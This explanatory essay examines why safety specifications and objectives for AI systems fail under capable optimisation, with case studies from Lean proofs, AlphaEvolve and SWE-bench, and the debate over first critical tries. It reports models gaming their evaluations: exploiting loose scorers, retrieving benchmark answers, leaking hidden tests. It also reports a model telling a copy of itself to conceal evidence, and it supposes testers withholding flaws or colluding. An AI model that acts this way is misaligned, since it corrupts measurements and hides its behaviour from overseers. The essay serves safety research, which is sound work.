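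| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Robot's objective | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The person benefits at first, because the robot moves resources from plentiful attributes to scarce ones. The robot then removes all remaining diversity, because that diversity uses resources that could produce more revenue.

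The main theorem says when this has to end badly. Let $U$ be the person's utility, and let $C(s) \le 0$ mean that the state $s$ is feasible. The condition is that for every level of utility $u$, the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are one way to get this, if each attribute adds less and less utility for the resources it uses. The theorem then applies to any objective that leaves out at least one attribute and always rewards more of those it mentions. For any level of utility, however low, optimisation eventually brings the person down to it or below, as long as one of the omitted attributes can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary: without it, some incomplete objective allows the robot to optimise fully and still keep returning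 to a tolerable state.

### When updating the objective helps

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person intervene at regular intervals. Each time, the person looks at the state of the world and gives the robot a new objective, keeps the old one or switches the robot off.

In the worst case this achieves nothing. A robot could destroy a vast amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the first check, so the only strategy that guarantees no loss is to switch it off immediately. To guarantee an improvement, the model needs further conditions:

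- The robot is efficient. It reduces an omitted attribute only as far as it has to in order to increase one that its objective mentions.
- The objective mentions the attributes that currently give the person the most utility for the resources they use.
- The robot changes the world slowly compared with the time between checks.
- The robot doesn't stop the person from changing its objective.

Under these conditions, every interval improves the person's situation until no group of attributes clearly matters most. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement are the right attributes to mention at the start, because a small amount of resources put into them adds seven times as much utility as the same amount put into diversity or well-being. When all four attributes reach 5, they matter equally and the total of 20 is the highest possible, so the person should stop the robot. If the robot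 can also hold every omitted attribute constant, the person can always reach the best state with a series of objectives that each mention two attributes.

The model supports repairing an objective as problems appear, but it assumes that the person sees every attribute and knows exactly how much each one matters. The only difficulty in the model is that the robot's objective can't include them all. Updating the objective at regular intervals won't fix the problem of a warehouse manager who doesn't know that racks can sway. Greater capability also makes the speed condition harder to meet, because a system that can rearrange a warehouse overnight leaves people less time to notice a problem.

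### A rule that can be satisfied

The robot in this model always gains by increasing its objective. A safety specification is different because a system can fully satisfy it. Once the warehouse robot has slowed to 0.5 metres per second, slowing further gains it nothing, so the theorem doesn't apply to the speed rule on its own.

But the robot has a task as well as a rule, and pallets per hour is the kind of incomplete objective that the theorem describes. The specification is meant to set minimum levels for the things the task leaves out. In the recommendation example, suppose a rule keeps diversity and well-being at 4 or above. After optimisation, the person gets 19.7, which is almost the maximum, instead of 14.1, even though the specifiers never worked out that the ideal value was 5. If the rule covers diversity but not well-being, well-being still falls to zero and the person gets 17.0.

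The floors can therefore be fairly crude, but there has to be one for everything that matters. This is a lower standard than a complete account of what people want, but still a high one. The specification allowed pallets across the aisle because it set no floor for people's freedom to move around the building, and someone writing a speed rule might never have thought to include one.

Limiting the task also helps. A robot that must deliver 40 pallets an hour, and gets no credit for more, has no reason to search for a plan that delivers 60. But it might still happen to meet its quota with a bad plan.

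### Four million verdicts

Marklund and colleagues estimate how much information designers would have to supply to make an objective safe before a very capable agent starts to pursue it. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that produce them. They also assume that most outcomes are much worse than the present, so a superhumanly capable agent with an arbitrary goal would cause a catastrophe, while an untrained one would just fall over. Their lower bound is

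$$\text{bits} \ge \frac{1}{p} \, D(v_{\text{safe}} \,\|\, v_{\text{arbitrary}})$$

$p$ is the average chance that a capable agent can bring about a particular outcome if it tries, for the outcome that makes this chance highest. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. It compares the value that counts as safe with the (slightly adjusted) value an agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal. If these values are 0.5 and 0.001, $D$ is about 4 bits. If $p$ is also one in a million, the designers have to supply about 4 million bits. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, so someone giving one verdict a minute during working hours would need 33 years.

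The $1/p$ appears because the designers don't know which outcomes the agent will be able to achieve. One safe outcome helps little if the agent can't reach it, so the objective must handle about a million alternatives correctly.

This resembles the specification that treats 1,048,576 situations separately, because the basic theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a value and argue that the number would probably stay very large, but they leave other kinds of generalisation to future work. The bound also doesn't cover rules about actions, such as a speed limit.

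They agree that designers can usually patch any particular failure once someone has identified it, but they think there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They leave open whether continual updating would avoid a catastrophe. They prove that, with however little information, some objective and some limited degree of optimisation will do better than an untrained agent, provided that untrained policies aren't all equally good in the real environment. A poor objective can therefore still be useful if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard.

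### What a proof can rule out

Advocates of verified AI have good answers to much of this. A proof that the robots satisfy $S$ covers every behaviour in the world model, so none of the software's plans will break the rule, whether it considers ten or ten billion. The verifier also analyses the program itself rather than how it behaves while people watch, so the software gains nothing by recognising a test.

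However, the software can still choose to block the aisle, because that plan satisfies the rule.

A planner can also select for errors in the world model. The bound $(1-\epsilon)^n$ assumes that the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, whatever the system does. An $\epsilon$ measured during ordinary shifts may be too low for a planner that uses the model to choose its steps. For example, if the model overestimates the grip of a painted floor, routes across painted floors will look faster than they are, and the planner will send more robots that way. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend assuming that powerful AI systems will create unprecedented situations, which is a reason to make world models cautious.

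The search for flaws can run on the specification itself, so it also works when a system could detect a test and behave differently. Specifiers can search before the new software arrives and look for any permitted run in the world model, including runs that the present robots would never find. In principle this deals with the growth of $R$, because the search doesn't depend on what any particular system can do.

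In practice, the specifiers need a way to find the permitted runs that a capable planner would choose.

### Using an optimiser as the tester

People debugging a specification can find flaws with fewer verdicts by solving the planner's problem first. They ask a tool for the permitted plan that delivers the most pallets, instead of any permitted plan, and then judge it. If one permitted plan in 1,000 is bad, someone who judges random plans finds a bad one about once every 1,000 verdicts. Someone who judges only the highest-scoring of 10,000 plans finds one about every three verdicts if bad plans score two standard deviations higher, and with nearly every verdict if they always score higher.

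Judging the winning plans also makes the statistics meaningful again. If the specifiers judge the winning plans for 300 different shifts and object to none, the rule of three puts the share of winning plans they would object to below about 1%. This bound applies to what the robots will do if they choose plans in the same way and future shifts resemble the ones tested.

An early version of this idea is *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, in which He and Dragan (2021) help people write a reward function for an autonomous car. A reward function scores the car's behaviour, and the car plans whatever scores highest. Designers normally revise it when they run into a traffic situation where it fails. He and Dragan's program looks for those situations in advance:

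1. The designer chooses weights for features such as speed, progress and distance from other cars, so that the car drives well in the situations tried so far.
2. The program treats these weights as evidence about what the designer wants, not as the final answer. Many other weights would explain the designer's choice almost as well, and the program keeps a large sample of them.
3. It takes a set of new traffic situations and works out how the car would drive in each under the different weights. It then picks the situation that should reveal the most about which weights are right.
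4. The designer sees how the car drives there and revises the weights.

He and Dragan tested this on a simplified task in which the car must merge into the leftmost lane. In simulations with a known right answer, their method improved the car's driving in new situations faster than showing the designer random situations or the most crowded ones. In a study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, the reward functions from their method led to the fewest violations of seven criteria, such as colliding or leaving the track.

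Crowded roads were poor tests, probably because the experts had already dealt with the problems that crowding causes. The program instead found quiet situations with subtle failures, including an almost empty road on which the car crashed into one of the two other vehicles. In some of the situations that experts rated as the clearest failures, the car broke none of the seven criteria. For example, it narrowly missed another car, which a test for collisions doesn't detect.

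The method needs a simulator and a realistic supply of traffic situations, and it assumes that some choice of weights produces the right behaviour everywhere. He and Dragan also acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to find the edge cases. With six features and a small simulated road, the program could plan for many possible weights in every situation it considered, but this would be much harder for a system that manages a power grid.

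*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a more direct way to use the optimiser to expose flaws. The method trains a system on a flawed reward function written by a person, then asks people to compare the system's behaviour with that of a trusted reference system. It corrects the reward function wherever the function gave too much reward, then repeats the process. On benchmarks designed to provoke reward hacking, this did substantially better than learning a reward function from people's comparisons alone. This is some evidence that repairing a wrong specification can work better than starting with nothing, at least when the optimiser is weak enough for people to see what it did.

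### Keeping up with the system

A tester has to find every flaw that the deployed system would find. Suppose one plan in 100,000 exploits a particular flaw. A tester that considers 10,000 plans has a 10% chance of finding it, while a system that considers a million will almost certainly find it. The specifiers would probably see no flaws in the test results and install the software.

The other side can also gain an advantage by searching more. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT went through several months of evaluation before its release, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day. A warehouse system that plans thousands of shifts across many sites will likewise search far more than any test team did, even if each search is no better.

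The most obvious tester is a copy of the system. It will have the same blind spots, but this is less of a problem than usual because the system can't deliberately choose a plan it can't find. The specifiers only have to repeat the search with a copy of the new version whenever they upgrade the system.

Unfortunately, this brings back the problem of concealment. The formula can't hide anything, but the tester can withhold a flaw it has found. The specifiers could plant some flaws, for instance by deleting part of the rule, and check that the tester reports them. However, a tester that recognises planted flaws could report only those. Using several testers from different developers would make an agreement to stay silent less likely, though each would again have to be as capable as the system.

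People also have to understand what the tester finds. The experts in He and Dragan's paper could watch the car drive and see that it nearly hit someone. A capable planner's best plan for a week in the warehouse might consist of 40,000 movements, each unobjectionable on its own, that together leave the heaviest pallets on the racks most likely to sway. The manager would probably approve that plan, as he approved the redesigned racks, unless the tester showed him a rack coming down.

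## What happened when capable AI systems met flawed specifications

Capable AI systems have already worked to satisfy many criteria that people wrote for a computer to check. In mathematics, the criterion can be a theorem stated in Lean or a program that scores constructions, and in programming it is usually a test suite. Each serves as a specification because it accepts some outputs and rejects others, and the people who wrote it can be wrong about which outputs it accepts. The stakes are lower than in a warehouse, where a flaw can injure someone, but these cases show how flaws were discovered, who recognised them and how well the repairs worked.

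### An Erdős problem that was too easy

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved problem 124 in Lean.

Problem 124 starts from a few different whole numbers $d_1, \dots, d_r$, all at least 3, such that

$$\frac{1}{d_1-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{d_r-1} \ge 1$$

The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since $\frac{1}{3-1} + \frac{1}{4-1} + \frac{1}{7-1} = \frac12 + \frac13 + \frac16 = 1$. The problem is to determine whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of powers of these bases, with each power of each base used at most once.

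The version that Aristotle proved is easy because the powers include 1, the zeroth power of every base. For 3, 4 and 7, the powers in increasing order are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. By Brown's criterion, such a list can make every positive whole number if it starts at 1 and no entry exceeds the sum of the earlier ones by more than 1. For any entry $x$, the powers of a base $d$ that are smaller than $x$ add up to at least $(x-1)/(d-1)$. Adding this up over all the bases gives at least $x - 1$, as the criterion requires.

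The harder version excludes 1 and possibly other small powers. With only 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on, no sum equals 5 or 6, and it is much less clear whether such gaps ever end.

Lean users discussed the proof on the day they heard about it, in a thread archived as *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Lean Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, wrote that before anyone got excited, someone who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the formal statement was right. Less than three hours later, Bloom wrote that the Lean statement correctly expressed a problem Erdős had posed in two collections in 1997. He added that a 1996 paper by Erdős and three colleagues contained the harder version, which Aristotle's proof did not appear to address.

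The Lean translation was therefore faithful to a flawed English original. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős left out a key hypothesis, and that nobody noticed until Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on the problem. In a longer version of the quotation on Hacker News, Tao adds that Erdős omitted the hypothesis from two of the three papers in which he stated the problem. Tao also describes a category of problems that are unexpectedly easy because of a technical flaw in their description.

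Bloom suspects that Erdős may have meant the harder version and miswrote it, though he calls this pure speculation. Erdős died in 1996, so nobody can ask him which version he meant. The practical fix was to treat the easier version as solved and the harder one as a separate problem.

Bloom had been making this kind of judgment for some time. Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each, according to Quanta Magazine. On problem 367, Alexeev let Aristotle complete the formal proof but wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits", according to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*.

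The formal statement matters even more when an AI system is scored on it. Epoch AI describes a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems, all open in August 2026, with a Lean statement for each. Bloom chose problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal, but an error in a Lean statement could make a hard problem easy. In the discussion of problem 124, Joseph Myers suggested measuring how common such errors are by running an AI system on every statement in formal-conjectures, a large collection of open problems in Lean, and reporting the successes, the failures and the misformalised statements. Repeating this as AI systems improve would also show how many flaws the weaker systems had missed.

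### When the Lean proof and the paper differ

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The company published a paper in ordinary mathematical language and a formalisation in Lean. Four weeks later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that the Lean code was not a faithful translation. For instance, the estimate in Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper is stronger than the one proved in Lean. The Lean code therefore doesn't guarantee that the argument in OpenAI's paper is correct.

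The mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If the final theorem in Lean states the problem correctly, a mismatch in an intermediate lemma doesn't affect whether the problem is solved. But a mathematician who reuses Lemma 8.6 from the paper would rely on a claim that no computer has checked.

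A month after the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

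For these results, people still have to check that each Lean theorem matches the claim in the manuscript. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, doesn't describe any such check. One would have been worth reporting, since a mismatch had just turned up in the company's most prominent proof.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Some revisions repaired proofs, while others corrected claims or clarified hypotheses, which changes the statement being proved.

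Outside experts have only begun to check the rest. Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a formal proof. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but worries about the majority that lack a Lean proof. A faithful formalisation would help with those, because Lean would have rejected the sign error.

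### Scoring programs with loopholes

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses numerical scores to improve its outputs step by step. In its usual mode, a language model writes programs that search for a mathematical object, such as a function or an arrangement of points. A scoring program, usually written by the user, runs each search program for a fixed time and scores the best object it finds. The language model then modifies the better programs, and the cycle repeats.

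In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. But it also exploited loopholes in the setup instead of finding genuine solutions, which they call a "cheating phenomenon". One kind of loophole arose because the scoring program checked a condition at only finitely many points when it should have held everywhere. Another came from cheap language models that gave unreliable answers.

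Here is a made-up example of the first kind. The system has to find a function that is never negative between 0 and 1, and the scoring program checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

$$f(x) = -\sin^2(10\pi x)$$

is zero at all eleven points, so it passes, although it is negative everywhere in between. Checking 101 points instead would catch this function, but $-\sin^2(100\pi x)$ would pass the new check. Adding points is therefore a narrow patch.

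A better repair is to accept only functions made of straight segments that join at the checked points. If such a function isn't negative at those points, it can't be negative anywhere else. This restriction rules out some useful functions, but every function that passes the check satisfies the condition.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that these systems need carefully designed and robust evaluation environments. They also checked some results separately after the search. In one problem, AlphaEvolve had to construct Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, and make them as small as possible. The construction had to work for every prime in an infinite family, but its score was an average over a limited number of primes, so it could in principle score well on those and fail on others.

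In three dimensions, other AI systems could close this gap. Deep Think derived formulas for the sizes of the sets, and the researchers compared these with the sizes they had computed for several primes. In one case, AlphaProof turned Deep Think's argument into a full proof in Lean. In four dimensions, the argument involved elliptic curves, which made it too hard for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare against, so the researchers checked the proof by hand. They were able to do this because the team included expert mathematicians and because a proof, unlike a score, can be checked step by step.

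### Tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks based on real repairs to open-source Python software. An AI system receives the code and a description of a problem and writes a change. It succeeds if the changed code passes hidden tests. Some check that the problem is fixed, and others check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

People had already repaired this specification once. In 2024, OpenAI asked expert programmers to review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three experts looking at each one independently, and kept 500. In February 2026, the company reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that many flaws had survived. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and a further team checked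 any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

- 35.5% had tests that required details of one particular solution.
- 18.8% had tests for features that the description didn't mention.
- 5.1% had other problems.

In one task, the software had to use type hints (notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds) when it drew diagrams. The tests tried to import `get_annotation`, a function the original programmer had added in their solution. The task description didn't mention it, so a correct solution without a function of that name would fail. In another task, the description covered one of three bugs in a mathematical function, but the tests covered all three.

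These tests are too strict, like the warehouse rule that stops the robot from driving away from someone. The earlier reviewers probably missed many of the flaws because the original solution contains the function the test needs, so nothing looks wrong when the two are read together. The flaw is easier to see when a model writes a different solution that works and the test rejects it.

About 82 of the 138 audited tasks were flawed, or 16% of the full set of 500. If those tasks were impossible and the rest were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so bad tests may have accounted for much of the apparent room for improvement.

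Some models solved tasks whose tests should have been almost impossible to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these tasks. One required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the solutions or task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

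### The replacement had the same flaws

SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation of the benchmark.

An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents examined these by running tests and reading the models' attempts, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This process labelled 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the set). Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and labelled 249 as broken (34.1%). The flaws included tests that were too strict, tests that passed incomplete solutions, and descriptions that left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour.

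The new benchmark had the same underlying problem as the old one. Both took their tests from the history of real software projects, where programmers had written them to check one particular change. OpenAI now hopes experienced developers will write new benchmarks specifically for testing AI systems.

OpenAI had an interest in the result, since broken tests are a convenient explanation for its models' failures. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports supporting evidence from an independent audit of the whole set. The auditor found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or narrow tests, raised the problem in the benchmark's repository, and received no reply. A refinement loop can stall in this way even after someone has found and recognised the flaw.

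According to the engineers, the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was that the tests checked too little, which made those tasks easy to pass. In about 180 other broken tasks, the tests or the description should have hindered a correct solution. Even if the best model had solved every task outside this group of 180, it would have scored about 75%, so its score of 80.3% must include at least 36 of them. To pass those, it may have guessed what the original programmers wanted, remembered their solutions or looked them up.

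The Decoder reports in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied the answer from a project's history of changes. The benchmark's tests accept a copied solution, although the people who set the task wanted the model to work one out.

The company Cursor tried to measure how often AI models looked up the fixes for benchmark tasks, according to a second-hand account by the software vendor Hyrax (2026). Cursor built an AI agent to read records of the models' attempts. In 63% of the successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max, the model had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web. When Cursor reran the benchmark with the history sealed off and internet access restricted, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

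Removing the 63% of successes that used retrieved fixes would have left a score of only 32%, but the actual score fell much less. This suggests that the model could have solved most of the tasks without looking up the answer, though it looked anyway. The repair worked because people could recognise a copied solution in the records and knew which route to close. Closing it let them measure the model's ability again instead of guessing from compromised results.

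### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported the largest effect of cheating on a published measurement. It estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup.

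METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using forbidden strategies. In one task, a model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

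| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | |

A model's measured time horizon can depend heavily on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30% and the time horizon is below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 16 hours. Excluding the four cheating attempts leaves three successes out of six, which puts the horizon at about 16 hours.

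Each method makes an assumption about what the model would have done if it couldn't cheat. Counting the cheating attempts as failures assumes it would have failed every time, which Cursor's results suggest can be far too pessimistic. Counting them as successes assumes it would have succeeded every time. Leaving them out assumes it would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, and also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

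METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems. (OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says that this review was about confidentiality and did not change its conclusions.)

METR could reject each exploit it detected, but it still wouldn't know what the model could do without cheating. To find out, it would have to close the loopholes, run the tasks again, and check the new version for loopholes too.

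### Flaws that nobody noticed

People recognised most of these flaws because a result looked odd:

| Criterion | When people reported the flaw | What drew attention to it |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 124 | 28 years after publication | an AI system solved an open problem with a very short proof |
| AlphaEvolve's scoring programs | during the experiments | solutions that exploited the setup |
| SWE-bench Verified | 18 months after release | models kept failing the same tasks |
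| SWE-bench Pro | after at least eight months of use | a detailed audit, after the trouble with SWE-bench Verified |
| METR's tasks | during the evaluation | attempts that METR detected as cheating |

Capable systems sped up the discovery of these flaws. Aristotle took only hours to expose a mistake that mathematicians had overlooked since 1997, and o3's attempts led engineers to find bad tests that an earlier expert review had approved. But apart from AlphaEvolve's scorers, people had already published or relied on the flawed criterion in each case before anyone found the flaw. A working robot with such a criterion as its safety rule would have been operating under it all that time.

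How quickly people recognized what had happened also depended on how much they had to understand. Bloom could judge the proof of problem 124 within hours because its human version was very short. Hansen's team published its comparison of the Navier–Stokes paper and the Lean code four weeks after OpenAI announced the proof, and the proof of the lemma in question is on page 96 of the paper.

This record can't show how often capable systems exploit a flaw without anyone noticing. The audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was good at finding tests that are too strict. It left out the other 362 tasks, most of which o3 presumably solved reliably. If the tests for one of those are too permissive, an incomplete solution will look like a success. The verifier in the warehouse misses permissive rules for the same reason.

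The SWE-bench Pro audit looked for permissive tests, but its reviewers disagreed about these more than about any other fault. The engineers reported low coverage most often, in about 69 tasks, while the AI-led review found it in only about 30. Even among the tasks that the filter had flagged, the AI-led review may therefore have missed more than half of the tests that checked too little. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

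METR raises a similar problem about cheating. It found the fairly obvious misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because a developer that detects and reports such behaviour would probably also detect something worse. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. In some incidents that OpenAI reported, the model had already told another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR adds that pre-release tests can't establish whether a model has improved or learned to hide its behaviour, because telling the difference requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

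## What a counterexample costs, and designs that limit the harm

Specifiers use a refinement loop to learn from failures, and the harm a failure does depends on where it happens. They can read the rule, run a simulation, test the robot on a dummy in a closed hall, or read an accident report to learn that the robot may pin a worker.

| Where the failure occurs | What it can reveal | What it misses | What it costs |
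|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis on paper | contradictions, rules that never apply, gaps that someone thinks of | consequences that nobody thinks of | some of the specifiers' time |
| Simulation in the world model | permitted behaviours that nobody imagined, including a capable planner's favourites | anything the world model leaves out or gets wrong | computer time and a verdict |
| Contained test | errors in the world model that show up under test conditions | rare or slow problems, and behaviour that a system shows only outside tests | broken equipment, or real harm if the containment fails |
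| Deployment | whatever actually happens, if someone notices | harm that nobody recognises or traces to the system | injuries and damage, sometimes permanent |

### When the world model is wrong

Paper analysis and simulation take few resources, but both assume that the world model is correct. In the warehouse's model, braking slows a robot by 1 metre per second every second, so a robot that starts to brake when a person is 7.2 metres away slows down in time. Suppose the brakes slow it only half as quickly on painted parts of the floor. A person walking towards the robot then comes within 3 metres while it is still moving at about 1.3 metres per second. The specifiers could simulate a million shifts without seeing this, because the simulated brakes work equally well everywhere. A contained test could reveal it on the first day if the test hall has a painted floor.

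A wrong model can also lead the specifiers to approve a bad rule. In the simulation, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second stops within 12.5 centimetres. If it starts braking 20 centimetres from someone's legs, it stops in time, and the specifiers accept the run. On the painted floor, the robot needs 25 centimetres to stop, so it hits the person. The rule permits too much speed at that distance, but no simulated run will reveal the problem.

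Physical tests miss failures that depend on conditions the tests don't reproduce. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, gives the example of Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could test a probe in a vacuum chamber but couldn't reproduce 11 months of weightlessness.

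A contained test can also cause the harm it was supposed to prevent. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests that were meant to be contained. Relying on a contained test to limit harm means relying on the containment, which may have flaws of its own.

### Failures that leave no second attempt

If the world model predicts a catastrophe, such as a blackout, specifiers can use the simulated event as a counterexample without causing a real one. But a catastrophe that the model doesn't predict can appear only in a physical test or in deployment, and if it is bad enough, nobody will be left to revise the specification.

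Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this the centre of his case for pessimism in *AGI Ruin*. He argues that people have to align AI correctly on the "first critical try", the first time they operate a system that could kill everyone if it is misaligned, because they can't learn from a mistake that kills them. They can still learn from weaker systems beforehand.

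He argues separately that the earlier lessons may not carry over. A more capable system has new options, so some problems may first appear at a dangerous level of capability, or come back after a patch that worked on weaker systems. Developers could try to provoke these problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, produce them in a realistic form, and find solutions that still work later.

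Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, accepts that there is a critical try but thinks people can learn a great deal before it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he points out that developers can keep training as capability gradually increases, instead of training a weak system and then making one large leap to a powerful one. A system that can do something dramatic will have had predecessors that did something slightly less dramatic, and researchers can study problems such as deception in those. He concedes to Yudkowsky that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failures won't force them to solve it in time.

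Joe Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) argues that drinking from a new bottle of water is, in a sense, a critical try, because you wouldn't learn from a fatal poisoning, but nobody worries about it because poison is so unlikely. People have also succeeded at hard things on the first attempt, such as landing on the Moon, by practising in less dangerous but similar enough situations. The dispute is then about whether weaker AI systems are similar enough to dangerous ones.

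*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a response to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that smaller AI failures will probably come before a fatal one. If capability grows continuously, people should see many failures of increasing size. They might ignore them all, but they wouldn't be taken by surprise. One commenter replies that gradual growth doesn't remove the gap between a failure people can study and one that kills them. Another describes how the warnings might stop. Suppose AI systems can reliably hide their intentions above one level of capability, but can take over only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the systems that hide badly, and would have to hope that their methods also worked on the ones that hide well.

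Both arguments have merit, and which matters more depends on the flaw. Slippery paint gives plenty of warning, because a robot skids a little at low speed before it skids badly at high speed. A planner that can look half a shift ahead might block an aisle for an hour before its successor blocks it all day. But a system that has a reason to hide a flaw may show less of that flaw as it improves. Repairs can also hide flaws, even if the system has no intent to deceive. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that training an AI system on human approval selects for mistakes that people systematically overlook, so the remaining problems become harder to see.

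In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky accepts that experiments teach us something, though critics sometimes read him as denying it. NASA learned a lot from earlier probes and would have done worse without them, but it hadn't learned enough to get one particular probe to Mars.

One response is to make fewer failures irreversible. Carlsmith suggests trying to ensure that no single AI system is ever in a position to take over, whatever its goals. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes prioritizing safeguards that let developers correct course if they turn out to have built a misaligned model. Ammann defends more specific designs for verified AI, which apply to robots as well as to more capable systems.

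### Narrow rules and cautious models

Ammann argues that specifiers can say which states a system must reach and which it must avoid for a particular use, without writing down everything people value. In a warehouse where the robots drive in fenced lanes, the rule might be to deliver the pallet without leaving the lane, and to stop if a gate opens. The specifiers then don't have to think about ladders, racks or people walking between the robots. Because they have fewer behaviours to judge, the specification should have fewer flaws.

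Under this rule, people and robots can no longer share the floor, and it is useless in a hospital corridor. Ammann answers that a general method could produce many narrow specifications. That may work, but each specification will need its own refinement loop, and some flaws will appear only when the systems operate together. For example, if 500 warehouses each allow their robots to start charging at midnight, they can all satisfy their specifications and still overload the local grid.

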